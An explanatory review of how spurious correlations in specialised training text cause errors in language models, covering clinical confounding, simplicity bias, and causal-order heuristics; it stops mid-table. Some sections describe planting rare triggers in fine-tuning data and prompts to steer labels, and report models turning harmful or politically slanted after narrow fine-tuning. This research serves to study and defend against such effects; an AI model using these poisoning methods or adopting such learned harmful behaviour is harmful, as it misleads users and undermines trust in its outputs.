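# Spurious correlations in specialised training data and the errors they cause in language models

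## Spurious correlations and how specialised text comes to contain them

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the right answer that holds in a particular dataset but is not the reason the answer is right. Machine-learning models learn statistical links from example data, so they can learn a spurious link as readily as a sound one, and they make errors where that link does not hold. Language models share this weakness, and text from a single narrow field, such as medicine or law, contains many spurious correlations. The clearest example comes from medicine, though the models involved were not language models and used a table of patient data.

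In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One of the project's methods produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited the data and explained the error. Asthma raises the risk, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

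The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma rule too, and shelved them. It knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but it worried that a network might hold similar rules that nobody had noticed (perhaps pregnant women also got prompt care and so looked safe). It used logistic regression instead, a simpler method that had also learned the asthma link but let a person find the weight for asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 of the patients, and asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had missed. Caruana's group suspected the same explanation for both.

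The asthma rule was correct as a prediction of how likely a patient was to die under the hospital's usual care. But the project needed to estimate how likely a patient was to die if sent home, which is a question about cause. None of the 46 features in the data recorded how intensively the hospital had treated the patient, so the two risks could not be separated using the records. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen under usual care, and asthma is a good predictor of that. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends partly on what the model is used for.

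### Definitions and history

A *spurious cue* is the feature in a spurious correlation, such as the entry for asthma in the pneumonia case. In text, it may be a single word or something more diffuse. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists such cues as the overlap in wording between a question and a passage, the position of the answer in the passage, and the style of the writing. A *core feature* is the evidence that makes an answer right and keeps doing so when the data change. A *confounder* is a third factor that influences both the feature and the answer and so links them. For instance, age raises the risk of both chronic kidney disease and death, so some of the link between the disease and death is due to age. Intensive care in the pneumonia case is not quite a confounder, because the asthma itself prompted the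 care, but the effect on the model is much the same. *Shortcut learning* is a model's reliance on spurious cues where the task requires core features.

The idea is older than the term. In the early 1900s a German horse, Clever Hans, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. Machine-learning researchers later wrote about the "Clever Hans effect", "dataset bias" and other problems, until *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that these were all one problem and called it shortcut learning. The paper defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under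 harder conditions. One of its examples was a program for finding pneumonia in X-rays, which had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Another was BERT, an early language model from Google, which could pick the right line of argument more often than chance by looking for the word "not". *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) uses "Clever Hans effect", "spurious correlation" and "shortcut learning" more or less interchangeably. The last two are better kept apart, because a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and shortcut learning is something that a model trained on the data may or may not do.

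### Four ways a corpus acquires spurious correlations

A domain-specific corpus is a body of text from one field, used to train or adapt a model. It can acquire spurious correlations through a common cause, selective recording, outcome leakage or chance.

A spurious correlation can arise when the source of a document affects both its wording and its likely label. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, studied 4,405 passages from clinical notes, some about pain patients at the University of Washington and some about intensive-care patients in a public database called MIMIC-III. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1 per cent of the Washington passages and 19.8 per cent of the MIMIC ones. Ding and colleagues attributed the gap to how each set of notes was assembled, not to a real difference in drug abuse between the two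 places. Notes from the two sources are also worded differently, so any wording that marks a note as coming from Washington becomes correlated with drug abuse.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, break this into two steps, from wording to source and from source to answer. With a handful of sources it comes to

P(answer | wording) = sum over sources of P(answer | source) × P(source | wording),

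where "wording" means only those parts of the note that have no bearing on the answer. Suppose that Washington's doctors, and nobody else, use a certain acronym for a clinic. Across the whole collection the rate of drug abuse is 32 per cent. For a note with the acronym, the formula gives 41.1 per cent, although the acronym has nothing to do with drugs. Now suppose that Washington starts to send in ordinary, unselected notes, and that only 15 per cent of them mention drug abuse. The acronym still identifies Washington perfectly well. A model that relies on it will go on estimating 41 per cent.

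Selection can also create spurious correlations, because records hold only what somebody had a reason to write down. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals to see how well laboratory tests predicted three-year survival. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether the test had been ordered was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. In a further comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of them. This is probably because doctors order tests, and order them at odd hours, when they are worried about a patient. In the pneumonia data, patients with no recorded value for one blood test came out as low-risk, which suggests that doctors skipped the test when a patient looked well.

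Researchers can add to the problem when they choose whose records to use. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that patients in a high category of illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the healthiest category. A study that keeps only well-documented patients therefore tends to select sicker ones.

Selection in ordinary prose is called reporting bias. News text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, as *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. There is some evidence that larger models cope with this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colour of everyday objects, which people seldom write down, and the large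 models of the time did much better than small ones. But a huge general corpus has plenty of indirect evidence about the colour of common objects, whereas the records of one hospital department may contain no such evidence to correct their reporting bias.

Outcome leakage is the presence in the input of information that exists only because the outcome is already known. An obvious case, given in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018), is predicting deaths in hospital from all the data up to the time of death. Leakage through clinical notes is subtler. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a medical version of BERT to predict whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. They used records of 1,956 operations at one centre and excluded notes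 dated after the point of prediction. The model still relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Staff had written notes such as "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" on the day of the operation, so the model was in large part picking up a decision that staff had more or less made.

This example is a borderline case of a spurious correlation, because some of the wording is legitimate planning, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. A forecast that repeats the plan may be accurate, but it is of little use to the people who wrote the plan. When Cho and colleagues masked the words in the training notes and retrained the model, it made fewer overconfident predictions of discharge but also missed more of the patients who did go home. Court and tribunal judgments raise the same difficulty, since judges write them after reaching the decision.

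Spurious correlations can arise by chance alone when a sample is small and has many features. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same task, used a training set of 1,251 patients and up to 10,000 words and two-word phrases, including phrases that occurred in as few as three notes. About 22 per cent of the patients went home the next day. If a phrase unrelated to discharge occurs in exactly three patients' notes, the probability that all three went home the next day is 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 1 per cent. Among a thousand such phrases, roughly ten would therefore seem to predict next-day discharge perfectly. A practical example is the pneumonia model of 2015, in which the estimated risk of death dropped for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues doubted that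 the drop was real because the data contained very few patients over 95.

Collecting more data of the same kind mainly reduces links that arise by chance, rather than those from the other three sources. If Cho and colleagues had ten times as many patients from the same centre, most of the chance links would disappear, but staff would still write "home tomorrow" in the notes. The usual check on a model has the same limitation. Developers normally train on part of their data and test on a randomly chosen part that they held back. This exposes a link that arose by chance in the training part, because the link will mostly be missing from the test part. A link that comes from a common cause, from selection or from leakage is in both parts, so a model that relies on it still gets a good score. Geirhos and colleagues use this difference to distinguish shortcuts from ordinary overfitting, and they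 add that simply enlarging a dataset rarely removes shortcuts.

### Why narrowness matters

All of this happens in broad collections of text too. The trouble with a narrow corpus is that it has so few counterexamples. Call the training examples in which the spurious cue agrees with the right answer *majority examples*, and those in which it does not *minority examples*. If a corpus has 1,000 notes and the cue agrees with the answer in 980 of them, a model that looks at nothing but the cue will be right 98 per cent of the time, and only 20 notes count against it. (Why training then tends to favour the cue over the core feature is a matter for the next section.)

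Minority examples mostly come from varied data. A phrase that one hospital prints only on surgical patients' forms may appear on every patient's form at another. The word "cough" will correlate more strongly with influenza in notes from a single bad influenza season than in notes from ten years. If everyone in a department writes in the same clipped style, the training data will lack other wordings of the same facts.

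In the extreme case, there are no minority examples. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes a collection of biological images, not text, that covers 16 genetic labels and draws on eight studies. Each label comes from only one study, and six of the labels are the only label in their study. For those six, anything that identifies the study also identifies the label. However carefully a model is trained, it cannot learn from these data to separate features of the label from features of the study, because the two always occur together. Across the whole test set, knowing the study removes 69 per cent of the uncertainty about the label.

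Adding data from a second source to fix a spurious correlation can make a model worse. *When More is Less* (2023) reports experiments with chest X-rays in which adding a second hospital's images sometimes lowered accuracy for the group of patients for which the model was least accurate. For most of the individual diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was rarer in the added hospital's data. Scans from one hospital share the same look, so a model trained only on them can't use that look to predict disease. When scans from two hospitals with different disease rates are combined, the look of a scan becomes a cue. A second source helps most when it breaks the link between cue and answer, and a source can differ from the first without doing that.

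### Training terms and measures

Specialised text usually enters a language model's training late. *Pretraining* is the first, general stage, in which the model learns to predict words in very large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the model's internal weights by training it further on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, often with a label attached to each text. In *prompting*, the user writes an instruction and the model responds without any change to its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved cases for the model to imitate. Pretraining can also include specialised text. The medical BERT in the discharge study was pretrained on clinical text before Cho and colleagues fine-tuned it on notes about spine surgery.

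*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If X is the text and Y the right answer, a shift occurs when the joint probability P(X, Y) differs between the two. Spurious correlations cause errors under such a shift because the cue can stop predicting the answer while the core feature still does. Du and colleagues cite a drop of more than 20 per cent in BERT's accuracy when the test data no longer resembled the training data. Their review mostly covers models with under a billion parameters, which are very small by present standards, so the figure may not apply to current models.

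Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can hide a great deal when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers report other measures as well. The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that a model wrongly marks as positive. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and *recall* is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

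F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. One of the models that Cho and colleagues built for the discharge task, a set of decision trees that used both word counts and structured patient data, predicted next-day discharge with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.82, which gives an F1 score of 0.74. Its false positive rate was 12 per cent. They also fine-tuned a version of the medical BERT on the combined data. It reached an accuracy of 78 per cent on 392 test patients because 304 of them stayed in hospital, but its F1 score for discharge was zero because it identified none of the 88 who went home.

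## How training leads a language model to rely on a spurious cue

Training adjusts a language model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions fall short of the right answers. The right answer is the next token (a word or part of a word) in pretraining, and often a label in fine-tuning. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, the usual loss on that example is −ln p, which is 0.11 when p is 90 per cent and 2.30 when p is 10 per cent. The training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

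This calculation does not depend on why a feature predicts the answer. When a model is trained to detect drug abuse in clinical notes, the Washington acronym from the previous section and a sentence about heroin both help to lower the loss, so gradient descent gives weight to each.

### The best predictor on the training data

A model that follows a spurious cue can be the best possible model for its training data. Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers, each equally common. The core evidence matches the right answer in 80 per cent of the training examples, because real evidence is often vague or incomplete, while a spurious cue matches the right answer in 90 per cent. Whichever answer is right, the evidence and the cue are wrong independently of each other.

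The cue is right and the core evidence wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of examples, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. When the two conflict, the odds therefore favour the cue by 9 to 4. The best predictor follows the cue in every conflict, so it always gives the cue's answer and is right in 90 per cent of examples. A model that used only the core evidence would be right in 80 per cent, and its average loss would be 0.50, about twice the 0.25 of a model that makes the best use of both.

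If the cue-following model is then used where the cue is uninformative and agrees with the right answer only half the time, its accuracy drops to 50 per cent, while a model that used only the core evidence would still score 80 per cent. The cue-following model also stays as confident as before. When the core evidence and the cue agree, the training data justify odds of 36 to 1, so the model gives its answer a probability of 97 per cent, but that answer is now right only 80 per cent of the time. When they conflict, the model gives the cue's answer a probability of 69 per cent, but that answer is right only 20 per cent of the time.

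A model can learn to use a cue even when the core evidence is more reliable. If the cue agreed with the answer in only 70 per cent of examples, the best predictor would choose the answer supported by the evidence whenever the two disagreed, but it would still use the cue to adjust its probabilities, because doing so lowers the loss.

In this example, the model relies on the cue because the evidence is less predictive than the cue. Neural networks can also rely on a cue, at least for a while, when the core feature is perfectly predictive. This has to do with the order in which gradient descent learns features.

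### Feature strength and simplicity bias

A very small model is enough to show the effect. Let the right answer y be +1 or −1. The model receives two numbers: the core feature, βc·y, which is always right, and the cue, βs·a. The value a equals y in a share α of the examples (the majority) and is the opposite of y in the rest (the minority). The constants βc and βs are the *feature strengths*, meaning how large each feature is in the input. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

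score = wc·βc·y + ws·βs·a.

The model answers +1 when the score is positive. The *margin* is y times the score, so it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which equals the −ln p from above once the score is converted to a probability.

Start both weights at zero. Every margin is zero, and every example has the loss of a coin flip, ln 2 or about 0.69. At that point, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes each weight by η/2 times the average of y multiplied by that weight's input. For the core feature this average is βc, because y × y is always 1. For the cue it is +βs in the majority examples and −βs in the minority, which averages to (2α − 1)βs. After one step,

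wc = (η/2)·βc and ws = (η/2)·(2α − 1)·βs.

Putting these weights back into the score gives the margins:

majority margin = (η/2)·[βc² + (2α − 1)βs²]

minority margin = (η/2)·[βc² − (2α − 1)βs²].

With βc = 1, βs = 2 and α = 0.9, the brackets come to 4.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. After one training step, the model gets every minority example wrong, even though one of its features predicts the label perfectly. The strengths are squared because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and also increases the effect of each unit of weight on the score.

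Neural networks trained by gradient descent learn simple, strong features before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict better. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of it for extremely wide networks. If βs(2α − 1) > βc, then for a period at the start of training the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. The loss on the minority therefore rises above ln 2 while the loss on the majority falls below it.

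The paper's condition has no squares, but in the main proof it agrees with the one above, because β there stands for a feature's strength in the network's *kernel*, a function that describes how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In the small linear model, the kernel is the product of the two examples' inputs, so a feature's strength in the kernel is the square of its size in the input. The paper's appendix tests the theory on a toy dataset in which β is the size of the input itself, but it mistakenly keeps the condition without squares. A more general result in the same appendix, applied to examples of equal strength, gives βs²(2α − 1) > βc². The two versions can make different predictions near the boundary. With βc = 1, βs = 1.2 and α = 0.9, the version without squares gives 0.96, which is less than 1 and so predicts no early errors. The squared version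 gives 1.15, which correctly predicts that the minority examples start out wrong.

The theorem covers only the start of training and does not specify how long that period lasts. It also assumes that separate sets of weights process the core feature and the cue, which may not be true of real networks. The supporting experiments use images. In one, Fazla and Hashemi trained a network to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The network's response to the background alone grew much faster than its response to the bird alone.

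In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) had already used a different method to prove that, in a two-layer network, a cue's early influence grows in proportion to its squared size times its correlation with the label. Their experiments also used images. When they trained a network on coloured handwritten digits, its output depended almost entirely on colour for about the first two passes through the data.

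Text has no equivalent of a large patch of colour, so it is less obvious what makes a feature strong there. One plausible answer is that the feature always takes the same form. Suppose that the cue is always the same word, that any of ten equally common phrases can express the core fact, and that every word or phrase has an input of size 1. Each phrase occurs in a tenth of the examples, so after one step its weight is a tenth of what a single fixed phrase would have gained. With α = 0.9, the minority margin is then proportional to 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, even though the cue is no larger than the core feature. A pretrained model already represents many paraphrases in similar ways, which narrows the gap, though probably by less for shorthand used only within a specialised field.

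### Why more training may not remove the cue

Further training solves the problem in the small linear model. With the same numbers and a step size of 0.01, the minority margin keeps falling for about 250 steps, to roughly −0.7. It then recovers and turns positive after about 900 steps, and from then on the model gets every example right. The cue's contribution to the score settles at about 1.1, while the core feature's contribution keeps growing, so the cue no longer changes any answer.

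This recovery depends on training for long enough, but fine-tuning is usually short, often just a few passes through the data. At 250 steps, when the model does worst on the minority examples, the average loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.22 and accuracy is 90 per cent. A developer who watched only those two figures might well stop there.

The recovery also requires a core feature that is never wrong. In the earlier example, where the evidence was right 80 per cent of the time and the cue 90, training to the end gives the evidence a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, and the cue a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. The model therefore follows the cue whenever the two conflict, and more training on the same data won't change that. Yang and colleagues prove a related theorem about noise. They divide the amount of noise in a feature by the feature's size, and show that if this ratio is much lower for the cue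 than for the core feature, the network's output on majority examples comes to depend almost entirely on the cue. If the cue's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is +1 or −1, apart from small error terms. The theorem describes a particular point early in training and requires that there be few minority examples.

A large network can also lower its loss by memorising the exceptions. In the previous section's corpus of 1,000 notes, the cue agrees with the answer in all but 20. Each of those 20 notes contains some incidental detail, perhaps an unusual drug or a misspelling, that a network with millions of weights can connect to the note's label. The loss on the 20 notes then falls to almost nothing, and training on the other 980 does little to reduce the network's reliance on the cue. Accuracy on the training data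 may reach 100 per cent, but the network still gets a new exception wrong because its incidental details are different.

### Cues that appear in very few examples

Neural networks can learn a spurious link from very few examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) tested this by adding a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class and measuring how often the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class in other images. For one pattern of random noise, one to three altered images out of 50,000 or more had a clear effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed the problem. The altered images were also easier to identify as training data from the network's behaviour, which suggests that the network had memorised them.

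Those were image classifiers, but there is similar evidence for a language model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They altered the 24,862 training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in about 0.3 per cent of the reviews. They then swapped the names in about 10,000 test reviews.

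| Test reviews | Original actor | Actor linked to positive reviews | Actor linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% right | 97% right | 54% right |
| Negative | 70% right | 33% right | 87% right |

The wrong name lowered the model's accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review containing the wrong name.

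Real cues are seldom this pure, so Eshuijs and colleagues also let each name appear in some reviews of the other kind. In one test, each name appeared in about 25 training reviews (0.1 per cent), of which about 20 were of the expected kind and 5 were not. The wrong name still lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points. That is a much smaller effect, but it came from only about 25 reviews, and the model had thousands of others from which to learn what praise and criticism look like.

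### Where the shortcut sits inside the network

Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the shortcut through GPT-2. Each of the model's layers contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. To find out which components mattered, the team ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a neutral name. They copied the internal values of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the prediction changed.

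Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads near the end of the network, especially one. The first MLP layer added information at the name's position, and the late heads used this information to push the output towards a label. The heads responded to the name largely independently of the rest of the review. To check the pathway's role, the team took reviews with a neutral name and replaced only this pathway's values with those from the run with the name linked to negative reviews. This reproduced 57 to 69 per cent of the name's effect across positive and negative reviews. The pathway therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the shortcut, and the finding concerns one small model and one kind of cue.

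Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, examined how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Their spurious factor is a trait of the answers in the training data, not a cue in the input, but the problem is similar. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, as if it had also learned to play a malicious character. In another of their experiments, a model fine-tuned on a right-leaning collection of financial advice from Reddit moved to the right on political questions unrelated to money.

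The proposed explanation has two parts. First, every training example contains the same trait, a political slant in financial advice, so the weight updates that teach it point in the same direction and add up. The updates that teach the task spread over many directions, because the task is varied (mortgages, pensions and so on). Second, the pretrained model assigns a low probability to the slant, so text containing it has a high loss and produces large updates. The task produces smaller updates, because the model can already do some of it. If both parts are correct, the largest single direction in the total weight change should be the one for the spurious trait.

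Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove this under assumptions that include a much larger average push from the trait than from the task. If the trait's push is five times the task's and the task spreads evenly over 16 directions, their bound implies that the overlap between the largest direction and the trait is at least 0.9 out of 1, ignoring sampling noise. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the trait's push is much larger, which they support mainly by argument. They also cite an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on insecure computer code gave harmful answers outside coding, but a model trained on the same code presented as teaching material did not.

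Gilligan-Lee's group also retrained the models while blocking any change along the largest direction. The harmful answers disappeared in a model trained on insecure code and fell to about a fifth in the medical model, and the political drift fell by more than half. This is direct evidence that the direction accounted for much of the unwanted trait, at least in these three cases.

### Cues picked up from a prompt

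A language model can also pick up a cue from a few examples in a prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four solved examples of a task such as judging film reviews. They added a meaningless trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of the examples that had one of the labels. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different correct label. With the word as the trigger, the accuracy of the larger of two GPT-2 models fell from 63 to 22 per cent on one set of reviews. Guessing would have scored about 50, so the model was following the trigger even though it conflicted with the content of the review. The same prompts hardly affected accuracy when the test texts had no trigger, so the odd wording had not simply confused the model.

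In a prompt with eight examples, a trigger that appeared in just one did more damage than a trigger that appeared in four. A writing style, such as imitation Shakespeare, also worked as a trigger.

A language model can pick up a spurious cue from the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent does not run while the model reads a prompt, so it can only cause this indirectly, through pretraining, which trains the model to continue patterns in text. If every example review that ends in a certain sentence is labelled "negative", the model can predict the label from that sentence, which is simpler than predicting it from the meaning of the review.

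Examples in a prompt can make a model less accurate even when nobody has planted a cue in them. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some test pairs used the same words in both sentences, as in "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer". The second does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will accept it. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, correctly rejected 41 per cent of such pairs with no examples in the prompt, but only 4 per cent with three examples drawn at random from an ordinary dataset. It still scored 58 per cent on ordinary pairs with three possible answers, where giving the same answer every time would score about 33 per cent, so it was not simply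 accepting every pair.

### Model size and reasoning

Tang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models rely more on shortcuts in prompts. The trigger word barely lowered the smaller GPT-2 model's accuracy, but that accuracy was already at chance level, so it had little room to fall. Among Meta's OPT models, the trigger sentence lowered accuracy on one set of film reviews by 22 points for the version with 1.3 billion parameters and by 34 points for the version with 13 billion. On product reviews, the smaller version lost more, 50 points compared with 35.

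Yuan and colleagues drew the same conclusion about size, but their results are also inconsistent. One of their tests used pairs such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited". With no examples in the prompt, the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters correctly rejected 25, 1 and 35 per cent of the pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second. With three examples, they rejected 33, 12 and 2 per cent, so the largest model went from best of the three to worst. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in the comparison, rejected 80 per cent with no examples and 92 per cent with three.

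Newer evidence suggests that size alone makes little difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, most of them recent, on two collections of inference problems. In the older collection, MNLI, the people who wrote the sentences left cues behind. They tended to use words such as "not" and "never" when they wanted a contradiction, for example. The writers of the other collection, ANLI, had the task of fooling strong models, so it contains fewer such cues. The experimenters deleted every noun and measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance survived:

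share kept = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

Two versions of the OLMo 3 model, with 7 and 32 billion parameters and the same training data, kept 68 and 70 per cent on MNLI, but 14 and 19 per cent on ANLI. The results differed far more between the collections than between the models.

A model might do well on damaged MNLI sentences because it had seen the originals in pretraining. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new problems from text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 imitated the style of MNLI and 148 avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the problems in MNLI style (50 to 75 per cent) than on those without the cues (37 to 57 per cent). When everything except nouns and verbs was deleted, including words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more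 of their accuracy on the problems without the cues. This is good evidence that current models use the cues, though the two sets differ in other ways, such as sentence length, and a single volunteer checked most of the problems.

A sentence without nouns gives a model little evidence, so relying on the cue is a sensible guess. The experiment therefore does not show that a model prefers the cue when good evidence is present. The models were right 93 to 98 per cent of the time on undamaged problems without the cues, so they can draw the inference. They may be most at risk of relying on a cue when other evidence is limited, as it often is in terse professional notes.

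Reasoning before answering helps in some cases. When Yuan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave worked examples, the large Llama 2 model rejected 66 per cent of the pairs with shared words, up from 4. But on the "unless" pairs, step-by-step reasoning without examples lowered its score from 35 to 25 per cent. The models' stated confidence also far exceeded their accuracy, even when they reasoned step by step.

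Longer reasoning can also lead a model to rely on a poor predictor. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, relied mostly on study hours when it answered at once, but it gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, and its predictions got worse. A few other models also got worse, while several showed no clear trend and one improved. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of real students with their grades largely corrected the problem. Examples in a prompt can create a false link, but they can also weaken one if they show the true relationship.

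Grok 4.7, from xAI, was the only model in the 2026 tests that always reasoned before answering. With the nouns removed, it kept 43 per cent of its accuracy above chance on MNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI, a much smaller gap than in any other model. But on the new problems it kept 50 per cent with the cues and 42 per cent without them, so it still relied partly on the cues even though it reasoned first.

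## Order of events and repeated claims learned as cause and effect

A language model can infer a false causal claim from a pattern in its training text, such as one event usually coming before another, or it can repeat a false claim that the text contains. With real subjects, the two are hard to tell apart. If a model generates the claim that a vaccine causes an illness, it may have inferred this from stories of people who fell ill after a vaccination or copied it from a website.

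*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) used 100 invented events, with names such as "event84", to rule out copying. The team created a hidden map of which events caused which, and a program wrote 40,000 short scenarios that fitted the map but never mentioned causes. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 36,000 of these and kept the rest for validation.

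The scenarios used three kinds of statement. Temporal statements gave the order of two events, as in "event67 occurred prior to event71". Spatial statements indicated whether two events happened in the same place, and counterfactual statements indicated whether one event would still have happened without the other. Some causal conclusions follow from these statements. For example, a later event cannot have caused an earlier one, and if Y would not have happened without X, then X caused Y. Joshi and colleagues also assume that events in different places have no direct causal link.

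After fine-tuning, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to causal sentences about two events, X and Y. The options were usually that X caused Y, that Y caused X, or that neither caused the other. For each option, the team averaged the probability of the last event number in the sentence over several wordings, and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer. Random guessing would pick each of three options 33.3 per cent of the time.

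### The position heuristic

In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only on statements about the order of events. Both copies learned that X came before Y, but one saw only sentences that named X first and the other only sentences that named Y first. The team tested both on pairs in which X caused Y on the hidden map.

| Training sentences | Test wording "X can cause Y" | Test wording "Y can be caused by X" |
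|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 93% right | 2% right |
| "Y followed X" | 0% right | 100% right |

The two test wordings mean the same thing, and so do the two training sentences. The models did well only when the test sentence named the events in the same order as the training sentences.

Joshi and colleagues call this the *position heuristic* and describe it as treating the event named first as the cause. That description fits wordings such as "X causes Y", but the model's preference was for keeping the events in the same order. After training on "X happened before Y", it almost always favoured "X is caused by Y", which keeps the order but makes X the effect. Order mattered just as much in sentences that made no causal claim, such as "X is related to Y". The model had learned which event to name first but nothing reliable about causes. When the test used both orders for every option, the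 model trained on X-first sentences chose "X caused Y" only 23 per cent of the time, which is less than chance.

Ordinary text may encourage this habit. Joshi's group took 40 well-known causal pairs, such as smoking and cancer, and searched for them in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. (Llama 2's training data is not public.) When both words appeared close together, the cause came first 61 per cent of the time.

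To test whether the fixed order caused the model to rely on position, the team rewrote some training sentences to name the events in the opposite order. Changing 10 per cent of the training sentences was enough to reduce this reliance. These minority examples were the only exceptions to the cue in the training data. Larger versions of the model, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, also relied on position when the order was fixed.

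Language models can make a similar error when they read ordinary stories, even without fine-tuning. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o stories in which each event caused the next. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. Some stories began with the first cause and others with the final effect, but all stated the causes outright. GPT-4o answered causal questions very well when the story began with the first cause and much worse when it began with the final effect.

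GPT-4o could work out the right order, however. When Yamin and colleagues asked it to list the whole causal chain and then took the answers from that list alone, it did equally well on both kinds of story. When they gave it the list together with the story, the errors came back. The model was therefore relying on a shortcut in a task it could do properly.

### The post hoc fallacy

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on sentences that named the events in either order, so that position was no longer a useful cue. The smallest model could now draw some of the right conclusions:

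| Training statements | Conclusion that follows | Model's score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 77% | 50% |
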